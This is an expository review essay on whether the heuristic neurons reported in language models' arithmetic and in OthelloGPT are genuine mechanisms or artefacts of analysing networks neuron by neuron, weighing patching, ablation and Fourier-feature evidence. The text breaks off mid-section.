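# Are heuristic neurons in language models real mechanisms or products of the chosen unit of analysis?

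## What a neuron-level finding is, and what would make it an artefact

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or short number) in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these predictions by dividing the network into parts and working out what each part contributes. Networks do not come with these parts marked, so researchers must choose a unit of analysis, meaning the kind of part to divide the network into. The most obvious candidate is the neuron, a single number inside the network that rises and falls with the input.

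In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how several language models do arithmetic by examining individual neurons. They found many neurons that each follow a crude rule, but no single algorithm tying them together. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, is strongly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Other researchers have divided similar models into different units and reported something more orderly. The disorder might therefore belong to the models, or it might come from looking at them one neuron at a time. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) states the general worry that analyses "will be doomed" if researchers assume the wrong basic units.

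### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Take the prompt "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B splits it into four tokens, because it treats every whole number up to 1,000 as one token. Each token enters as a vector (a long list of numbers), and at each token position the network keeps a running total to which every layer adds its output. This total is the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it, the output *a* of an attention block and the output *m* of an MLP block:

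$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, "158" has the highest logit.

Attention moves information between positions. In this prompt the two numbers sit at the first and third positions while the answer has to come out at the fourth, after the equals sign, and a few attention heads (the independent units of an attention block) copy what is needed across. The MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get a longer hidden vector, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to that vector, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's own size. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector after the nonlinearity.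 Leaving out constant terms, the block's output is a sum over neurons:

$$m = \sum_n h_n v_n$$

Here $h_n$ is the activation of neuron *n*, a number that depends on the input, and $v_n$ is its output vector, which stays fixed after training. The neuron can therefore only add $v_n$, scaled by $h_n$, to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed an interpretation that many later studies adopted, in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern and its output vector is the value that the block retrieves when the pattern occurs.

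Llama models use a gated version of the block, which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, describe in terms of three weight vectors per neuron. Two of them, the gate vector $g_n$ and the up vector $u_n$, read from the stream, and the neuron multiplies the two readings:

$$h_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The third vector is the output vector, and the sum over neurons stays the same.

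The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 fits this scheme. Its activation is high when the answer is in that range, and its output vector raises the scores of number tokens in the range. The scores of 157 and 171 rise along with that of 158, so other neurons have to separate them. Neurons like this one are called heuristic neurons, and the bag-of-heuristics claim is that their unordered sum solves the task. The equation alone is not evidence for this claim, because it holds exactly for every MLP block, including one whose neurons follow no describable pattern.

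### How researchers test what a neuron does

A neuron's activation can match a pattern perfectly without affecting the answer, so researchers change the activation and measure the effect. The most common method is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its internal values, then run it on a second prompt while overwriting a chosen value with the saved one, and see how the output changes. In the arithmetic study, the researchers could save a component's value on "21 + 17 =", insert it while the model processed "226 − 68 =", and measure how much probability moved from 158 to 38.

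The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting a value from a good run into a spoiled one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a value from a spoiled run into a good one tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, a necessity test misses both, because spoiling one of them changes nothing. A bag of heuristics is vulnerable to this problem, since many neurons support the same answer and each may look dispensable when tested individually.

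Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets a component to zero, or to its average value over a set of prompts, and observes what the model gets worse at. For example, a researcher might zero every neuron that fires when the first number is even, then count how many sums the model gets wrong. The average is usually a better replacement than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most components and can push the network into states it never otherwise enters.

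Faithfulness turns ablation into a score for a whole explanation. The researcher ablates everything outside the proposed set of components (the circuit) and asks what share of the performance remains. With *P* for performance,

$$F = \frac{P(\text{circuit only}) - P(\text{everything ablated})}{P(\text{full model}) - P(\text{everything ablated})}$$

Suppose the full model scores 1.0, a model with everything ablated scores 0.2, and the circuit alone scores 0.9. Faithfulness is then (0.9 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2), or about 0.88. Nikankin and colleagues measured performance by the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit. Their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B, made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A circuit with a high score may still lack some relevant components, since spare components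 may do the same work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore also test completeness by ablating the circuit and checking that little performance survives.

These scores depend partly on the experimenter's choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the ablation procedure on circuits that other groups had published and found that seemingly insignificant changes moved the scores a lot. They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For example, Nikankin and colleagues took their averages over arithmetic prompts, so an ablated component still carries whatever those prompts have in common, presumably including the fact that a number should come next. The 0.96 therefore mostly reflects which number the model gives, and is little evidence of why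 it gives a number at all.

### Axes, and why neurons are not arbitrary ones

A vector's coordinates depend on the choice of axes, which is called a basis. Suppose a network stores one quantity *x* along a direction of length 1 that has the same positive coordinate on each of 100 axes. That coordinate is 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the stored vector has 100 coordinates equal to 0.1*x*. Zeroing one of them reduces the quantity, as measured along the original direction, by only 1%. The quantity therefore appears to come from 100 minor contributors, but if the axes are rotated so that one lies along the direction, the same vector has one coordinate equal to *x* and 99 zeros.

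In the residual stream, nothing in the architecture favours either set of axes. Layers read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so one could rotate the stream by a matrix *M*, adjust the writing weights to match, and build the reverse rotation into the weights *W* that read from it:

$$(W M^{-1})(M r) = W r$$

Rotating the residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read from and write to it to match, could change every coordinate without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning no set of coordinates that the architecture singles out.

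Neurons differ from residual stream coordinates because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Adjusting the neighbouring weights therefore can't generally compensate for a rotation of an MLP block's hidden layer, as it can for a rotation of the residual stream. This makes the neurons a privileged basis. The 100 weak coordinates above might only reflect a bad choice of axes, but the network does compute the values of 100 weakly active neurons one by one.

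That is the best general reason to take neurons seriously, with two qualifications. First, the privilege applies to the hidden layer and not to the block's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Later layers receive only the sum, with no record of which neurons produced it, and the sum may well be simpler than the list of its terms. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of units of analysis, also uses the word "neuron" for the coordinates of a block's output, and Arora and colleagues object that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used those coordinates. Second, factors other than architecture can make a coordinate special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined evidence that the stream's coordinates do stand out in practice. They tentatively attributed this to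 Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

### Polysemantic neurons and the rival units

A privileged basis makes a network more likely to align its features, the properties of the input that it represents, with individual neurons, but does not guarantee it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that seems to respond only to answers between 150 and 180 might also fire for place names or punctuation, and an experiment that uses only arithmetic prompts would never reveal this.

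One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in small networks trained to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. The networks represented only the 5 most important features when all the features were always active, but more than 5 when each was rarely active. Representing more than 5 caused some interference between features, but this was tolerable because two rare features are seldom active together.

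Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. Even without superposition, a layer with 100 neurons and only 10 features could have polysemantic neurons, because the features' directions may not line up with individual neurons. In that case, a rotation is enough to give every feature its own axis, but under superposition no rotation can do this.

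There are three alternatives to the neuron as a unit of analysis. Dictionary features are units that an auxiliary network, either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, learns so that only a few are active on any input. Geometric accounts use subspaces, such as a plane in which the last digit of a number appears as an angle. Parameter subcomponents are simple pieces of the weight matrices, learned so that the model needs only a few for any input.

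Neurons have a practical advantage over all of these because they are already part of the network, so a researcher can list them and test every one. A layer has infinitely many possible directions, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* notes that finding the useful ones generally takes new parameters that were never part of the network, and that searching for them can introduce distortions. This doesn't make the neuron the right unit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat the unit as a hypothesis and test it against evidence from neighbouring levels, instead of assuming that a model organises its work at whatever level their method gave good results.

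### Three things "artefact" can mean

Someone who calls heuristic neurons an artefact of the unit of analysis could be making any of three criticisms, and answering one may not answer the other two.

The plainest way for a finding to be an artefact is that the neurons do not do what the study claimed. The neuron for 150 to 180 might track the answer without affecting it, or affect it in a way that has little to do with the range. Targeted ablation can expose the first kind of error, because if the label is right, removing the neuron should hurt answers inside the range more than answers outside it. The second kind is harder to catch. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance (changing the part changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the part contributes), and cite a warning from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a brain region in a zebra finch stops its song, but after permanent damage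 to the same region the song comes back. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself did. Labelling adds another risk. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types of heuristic by patterns that humans can recognise.

Critics can also accept that every neuron does what the study claimed, but argue that the disorder disappears in a shorter description using another unit. For example, ten neurons might each fire for one last digit of the answer, which gives ten rules if they are listed separately. But if their output vectors all lie in one plane, each a tenth of a turn further round than the one before, all ten can be described by saying that the block writes the last digit as an angle. The neurons would be real and the list of rules would be true, but it would be wrong to infer from the list that the model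 has no systematic method. For this objection to succeed, the shorter description must stay short even when it includes a specification of the new unit (here, the plane). Interventions should also confirm it, so that turning the angle by a tenth of a turn changes the model's last digit by one.

The remaining possibility is that several descriptions fit equally well and the researcher chooses among them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define this precisely using an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available ways of interacting with a model cannot tell apart. On their account, ablating a circuit establishes that this ablation changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour could be located only in that circuit. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told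 apart with a magnet. Researchers might likewise break a tie between neurons and some other unit by finding an intervention for which the two descriptions predict different results. If there is no such intervention, there is no basis for calling either one the model's own unit. Hu and colleagues point out that learned sparse features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity either.

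## The case that heuristic neurons are the mechanism

The most detailed case for the neuron as a unit of analysis comes from a study of arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues. They examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. They narrowed their search from whole blocks to single neurons, assigned rules to the neurons, and then removed neurons to see whether the rules predicted which answers would get worse.

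### From blocks to 200 neurons per layer

They began by patching every attention head and MLP block in turn, using pairs of prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". Call the original answer *r* (here 158) and the other answer *r′* (38). If *P* is a probability before patching and *P\** the same probability afterwards, the effect of a component is

$$E = \tfrac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

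Suppose patching one block lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The ratios are 1.5 for 158 and 3 for 38, and the effect is 1.25. A patch that changed nothing would have an effect of 0.

In Llama3-8B, the patching results suggest that the first MLP block adds numerical properties to each number at that number's own position. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, for example, and another for numbers ending in 8. Three attention heads then appear to bring the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position, where the later MLP blocks produce the answer. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream at every layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards.

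The researchers next patched individual neurons in those later layers and found that very few had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, and replaced the others with their averages. Different operators rely on partly different neurons. For a pair of operators, on average 54% of the neurons important to at least one are important to both. The researchers therefore define a separate circuit for each operator, with 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in all.

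High faithfulness is a weaker result here than it sounds, because the score is based on logits, not accuracy. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and the highest logit is 20, the performance score is 0.95 even though the model gives the wrong answer. The 200 neurons clearly carry most of the signal for the right answer, but the score alone doesn't measure how often they would produce the correct sum.

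### How a neuron gets its label

The researchers plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 to see what it responds to. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the neuron's output vector, to find the tokens the neuron makes more likely.

Nikankin and colleagues use the term "direct heuristics" for neurons that respond to a combination of both numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. One neuron in layer 31, for example, fires for sums in the 250s, and the ten number tokens whose scores it raises most all lie between 250 and 259. Other neurons, called indirect heuristics, respond to only one of the numbers and often raise the scores of tokens with no obvious pattern. They seem to supply information to later layers. The researchers sorted the heuristics by hand into five types.

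| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the answer lies in an interval | subtraction answers from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | a number or the answer leaves a given remainder | subtraction answers divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | the digits match a template | sums with 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | raises "0" in subtraction |
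| Multi-result | a division has one of a few unrelated answers | answers of 4, 5 or 7 |

The model can find the right answer even though each rule also fits many wrong answers, because the neurons' contributions add up. Suppose the right answer is 158, and one neuron adds one point to every answer from 150 to 180, a second does the same for every answer ending in 8, and a third for every answer with 5 in the tens place. Then 158 gains three points, while 168 and 157 gain two each.

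An algorithm assigned the labels in bulk. For a heuristic *H* that covers *k* of the possible prompts, it finds the *k* prompts on which the neuron is most active, calls this set $T_k$, and measures the overlap:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|T_k \cap H|}{k}$$

For direct heuristics, the algorithm first multiplies a neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. A neuron gets a heuristic's label if it scores 0.6 or more for that heuristic, and it can get several labels. The algorithm labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator. The researchers found no clear pattern in the rest.

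The researchers had no known correct labels to calibrate against, so they chose the 0.6 threshold by estimating false matches by hand. The threshold is also much stricter for some heuristics than for others. A neuron unrelated to a heuristic would score, on average, the share of all prompts that the heuristic covers. That share is about 0.09 for "the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180", so a score of 0.6 is strong evidence, but it is about 0.5 for "the first number is even", so 0.6 is not far above chance. The 91% therefore includes some labels with much weaker evidence than others.

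### What removing the neurons does

In the first test, the researchers removed one heuristic at a time by setting every neuron labeled with it to zero. For each heuristic, they used 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that did not, all of which the model had answered correctly. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on the others. Nikankin and colleagues say accuracy did not fall further because some neurons do not fire on all the prompts their label covers, and because several other heuristics also support the answer to each prompt.

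In the second test, the researchers started from a prompt such as "226 − 68 =". Using only the two numbers and the correct answer, they listed the heuristics that should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched them. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated labels. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

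These experiments are good evidence against the simplest artefact objection, that the neurons track the answer without affecting it. They are weaker evidence about what each neuron contributes. Zeroing a neuron that is already near zero changes almost nothing, so zeroing one that fires only for even first numbers can only damage prompts with even first numbers, whatever the neuron writes to the residual stream. Neurons with unrelated labels will mostly be inactive on the prompt being tested, so removing them is a weak control. A stronger control would remove neurons that are equally active on the prompt but have no matching label.

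The researchers also compared 50 prompts answered correctly with 50 answered incorrectly to find out why the models sometimes fail. The incorrect prompts had more matching heuristic neurons, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the failures. The neurons' total contribution to the logit of the right answer was slightly higher on the correct prompts, so the researchers attribute failures mainly to weak promotion of the right answer. But the difference is small, and the measure leaves out how strongly the same neurons promote wrong answers, which affects the model's output just as much.

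Two of the four models get most of the prompts wrong. Pythia-6.9B answers 43% correctly and GPT-J 37%, compared with 95% for Llama3-8B. Even these low scores overstate the two older models' ability, because half of the permitted division prompts have the answer 0. Pythia answers only 4% of the subtraction prompts correctly. Since the circuit analysis used prompts that the model had answered correctly, for these two models it explains only the minority of cases in which their method works.

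Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout training, so Nikankin and colleagues could analyse it at intervals of 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each earlier stage, the heuristic neurons that kept their role to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution. Removing the neurons matched to a prompt also badly damaged the model's arithmetic at every stage. There is therefore no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier method, at least after step 23,000.

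### The same neurons in words and code

All of this evidence comes from prompts written only in symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) searched Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models for the important neurons, with separate searches for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. If the heuristics were merely responses to a particular prompt format, the three searches should have found different neurons.

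The researchers found that the three sets shared a substantial core of neurons. The overlap was greatest when they kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and shrank as they included less important ones. When the sets were large enough (about 100 to 500 neurons per layer), keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved almost all of the faithfulness in addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the shared neurons made faithfulness drop rapidly, while removing random neurons had little effect. The experiments left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the results apply only to the last stage of the calculation.

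In the most striking experiment, Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solves in one format but gets wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying roughly the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. That seems right, but the result may not depend on copying neurons in particular. Late in a successful run, these neurons are already writing the right answer, so copying them transfers the answer along with whatever rule produced it. Copying any other unit that carries the answer at that point might work as well.

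The evidence that formats share neurons is stronger than the evidence that those neurons keep the same rules. The study checked the rules using the original study's labelling method. On average, only 30.6% of the labelled neurons received exactly the same set of heuristic families in all three formats, with a range from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Partial agreement was higher. Jaccard similarity (the number of shared families divided by the total number of distinct families) averaged 0.75 between two formats and 0.64 across all three, well above what shuffled labels produced. Some of this agreement is built into the method, because a direct heuristic's score depends partly on the neuron's output vector, which is the same in every format.

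### A board game with a known answer

The rules that neurons contain are easier to check in Othello than in arithmetic, where nobody knows in advance what those rules should be. OthelloGPT is a small eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from random games, without seeing the rules or the board. It internally represents whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move, or belongs to the opponent.

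In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that detect the arrangements that make a move legal. In Othello, a player may move to an empty square if a straight line from it runs through one or more opposing pieces and ends at one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such arrangements. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected a group of them almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.99. Neurons of this quality in layers 4 to 6 that serve a single move could account for 75.2% of the arrangements. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including all neurons raised the figure to 90.6%.

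Removing a single pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, removing one instead raised the probability of its move by 15% on average.

A follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), automated the search by training small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board. In layer 5, trees with at most four successive questions explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then removed the neurons that a tree linked to one arrangement, such as a diagonal, and compared positions where that arrangement made a move legal with positions where a different arrangement made the same move legal. This is a better control than most in the arithmetic studies,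 because the move is held constant. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the control cases.

That tenfold difference supports the labels, but the model usually still predicted the move. Singh and colleagues infer that they were missing other mechanisms, and they acknowledge that treating neurons as the natural unit is an assumption. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 also could not be described well by a short rule. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, studied how the model computes which pieces a move flips, and considers the results mild evidence against the single-neuron account.

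### From local rules to "no algorithm"

Suppose that the neurons matter and that their labels are correct. It still does not follow that the model has no algorithm, because a fast parallel algorithm can look like a heap of local rules when someone lists its parts. A commenter on the OthelloGPT post made this point using a standard circuit for adding binary numbers. Such a circuit can work out all the carries at once. With $a_j$ and $b_j$ as the digits at position *j*, the carry into position *i* is

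$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k \vee b_k)\Big)$$

A carry reaches a position if both digits are 1 at some lower position and at least one digit is 1 at every position in between. Each part of the circuit checks one small pattern, and no part performs addition. A researcher who recorded the parts one by one would get a long list of pattern detectors, yet a one-line rule generates the whole list, and the circuit always gives the correct answer. The commenter suggests asking whether the list of heuristics has a similarly short description.

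On this criterion, the evidence from OthelloGPT is mixed. The 1,036 arrangements all follow from the one-sentence rule for legal moves, so the neurons that detect them look much like a parallel version of that rule. The case for real heuristics is stronger in the earlier stage, where the model computes who owns each square. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found one rule there that marks a row of squares as the opponent's after a certain move. It sometimes fires when one of those squares belongs to the current player, and later layers correct the mistake. But they say they can't rule out that the model also uses a succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

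The model may not have been able to do better than heuristics. Other commenters pointed out that replaying a game takes up to 60 successive updates, while the model has eight layers and can't use its finished representation of an earlier board to compute the next one. This explanation applies less well to arithmetic, since the circuit above shows that addition needs only a few parallel steps.

For arithmetic, one candidate for the short description is that models work digit by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) selected neurons in Llama3-8B whose activations depend on the digits at one position, and swapped their values between prompts. In one example, replacing the units neurons' values with those from 261 + 512 = 773 changes only the last digit of the model's answer to 347 + 231, from 578 to 573. Across 200 addition pairs, these swaps produced exactly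 the intended answer 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may partly be fragments of these digit circuits. A neuron that fires when the answer leaves remainder 4 on division by 5 responds to a last digit of 4 or 9, and a neuron that fires for answers from 900 to 999 responds to the first digit. In a small qualitative check, they found that neurons with such patterns usually belonged to the matching circuit.

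This would explain some of the bag of heuristics, but probably not all of it. The neuron for answers from 150 to 180 depends on both the hundreds and tens digits, and divisibility by 8 depends on all three digits. The digit circuits are also very large, together containing an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer. Most of the experiments avoided carries. When the researchers swapped in units neurons from a sum with a carry, the last digit usually changed, but the carry wasn't added to the tens digit. Something else must therefore handle carrying, without which column addition would be three separate lookups.

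Nikankin and colleagues had already considered another orderly description, from Zhou and colleagues, who reported earlier in 2024 that models add using Fourier features. These features encode a number by the sine and cosine of its position in a repeating cycle. Nikankin and colleagues accept the finding but consider it partial because it covered only addition, in models with extra training on arithmetic. In their account, Fourier features are some of the many inputs that heuristics use. This objection is about coverage, so it doesn't rule out a richer geometric account, such as the helix that other researchers proposed in 2025.

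They also warn that their results may not carry over to models that read and write numbers one digit at a time, since human methods of column arithmetic depend on separating the digits. Baeumel and colleagues examined one such model, Gemma 2 9B, and found that its task is different because it has to produce only the first digit of the answer before moving on. At that stage, no neurons were sensitive to the units digits. This confirms that how a model splits up numbers affects what researchers find inside it, but it does not settle whether Gemma produces each digit with heuristics.

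### Telling heuristics apart by their mistakes

An exact method and a set of crude rules should fail in different places, which gives another way to tell them apart. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" An exact method would convert both lengths to the same scale. A cruder method would count "the first number is larger" as a point for 110 cm and "the second unit is larger" as a point for 1.2 m, then weigh the two.

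The models made most of their mistakes when the quantities were close. In those cases, the two crude cues explained 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference between two metric lengths, while the true difference between the lengths (on a logarithmic scale) explained only 2%. This is stronger evidence for heuristics than the failure analysis in the arithmetic study, because the cues predict which answer the model will favor when it is likely to be wrong.

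The researchers also steered the model's answer by intervening on parts of its activity that they had matched to the difference in numbers and the difference in units. This is weaker evidence than the error pattern, because adding the two differences on a logarithmic scale gives the exact answer. A model could therefore keep them separate and still use a correct algorithm. Sasaki and colleagues say their analyses do not completely rule out other explanations.

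The researchers predicted the model's preferences from the inputs and intervened on learned subspaces of several hundred dimensions, so none of this work used neurons as the unit of analysis. At least one bag of heuristics therefore appears without a neuron-by-neuron analysis, although comparing quantities is a different task from adding them.

### Whether heuristics are all an explanation needs

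A more radical defence holds that researchers do not need to find the model's true units. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes treating heuristics as the basic objects of study, where a heuristic is any simple, local function that a network has learned. An explanation would be good enough if it represented the computation correctly and completely, included nothing superfluous and made sense to people. The post accepts that several different sets of heuristics could meet these conditions for the same output. On this view, the choice of unit is partly up to the researcher, and this is not a problem.

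The post acknowledges that the main weakness of this view is that any computation can be broken into simple functions if there is no limit on how many are used. Its author replies that the substantive claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces. A commenter objected that this doesn't follow from the definition, since a computer made of millions of logic gates is not easy to understand even though each gate is. Another proposed limits that would make the idea testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in the layers below.

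A disagreement in the comments illustrates the difficulty. It concerned how GPT-4 decodes messages in which every letter has been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model does especially well with a shift of 13, the most common in online text, which suggests memorised rules. But it also does better with a shift of one, the simplest case, than memorised rules would predict, and one commenter took this as evidence of a general method. The post's author replied that repeatedly applying a somewhat unreliable heuristic for moving a letter one place would also explain this result, and allowed that such a set of heuristics might fit the commenter's definition of an algorithm.

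## The case that numbers are handled as geometry

The most developed candidate for a short rule behind the many heuristic neurons is that a model represents a number as a set of angles, like the hands of several clocks, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Researchers first identified this method in small networks trained only to add, and later looked for it in language models.

### Small networks that add angles

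Modular addition wraps round like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which makes 100 + 20 equal 7. The network first memorised the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on and became accurate on the rest only much later, a delayed jump called grokking.

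By then the network had learned to place each number *a* at the angle $w_k a$ on several circles, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and each circle has its own whole number *k*. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. Its attention and MLP layers then produce the cosine and sine of the combined angle. If θ and φ are the angles of *a* and *b* on one circle, they follow a standard identity (and its counterpart for the sine):

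$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

The score of each candidate answer *c* is then approximately

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed weights. Every cosine reaches its maximum when *c* is the right answer. One wave alone would also give high scores to some wrong answers, but waves with different values of *k* favour different wrong answers, so only the right one gets a high total.

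The network used five values of *k*, and this formula explains 95% of the variation in its logits. Interventions also supported the formula. The sines and cosines for the five circles take up ten directions in the MLP's hidden layer. Keeping only those directions halved the network's loss (its prediction error), while removing them made its predictions worse than uniform guessing.

The neurons in this network fit the geometry well. For 433 of the 512, sines and cosines from a single circle account for more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those activations with the fitted formulas left accuracy unchanged. Describing these periodic detectors one by one would be accurate, but a few lines of trigonometry describe what they do together.

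But finding numbers on a circle does not settle how a network adds them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found two methods that start from the same circles. They call the method above the Clock. In the other method, the Pizza, the network averages the two points. On a 12-hour dial, the point midway between 1 and 5 lies on the line that joins 3 and 9. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 6 on the dial, such as 2 and 4 or 8 and 10, lies on the same line. The network then only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, whereas the Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

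The two methods give different scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula falls to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On the dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums differ. Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. In a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. The network compensated for this weakness by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

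Which of the two methods a network learned depended on its width and on how much its attention could vary, and many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' strict test for circular representations, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. A circle is therefore one of several solutions, even for a task that wraps around, so researchers have to check for it in each model.

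### Periodic features in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found periodic structure in how a language model adds. There was little reason to expect circles there, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap round. They trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% correctly. They then took the scores that each attention and MLP block adds to the number tokens, and split these scores into waves along the number line.

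For 15 + 93, one MLP block raised the score of every even number. Other blocks raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, or of numbers of about the right size. Long waves in the scores narrowed the answer to numbers near 108, and short waves selected 108 from among them. Across the test set, the strongest short waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

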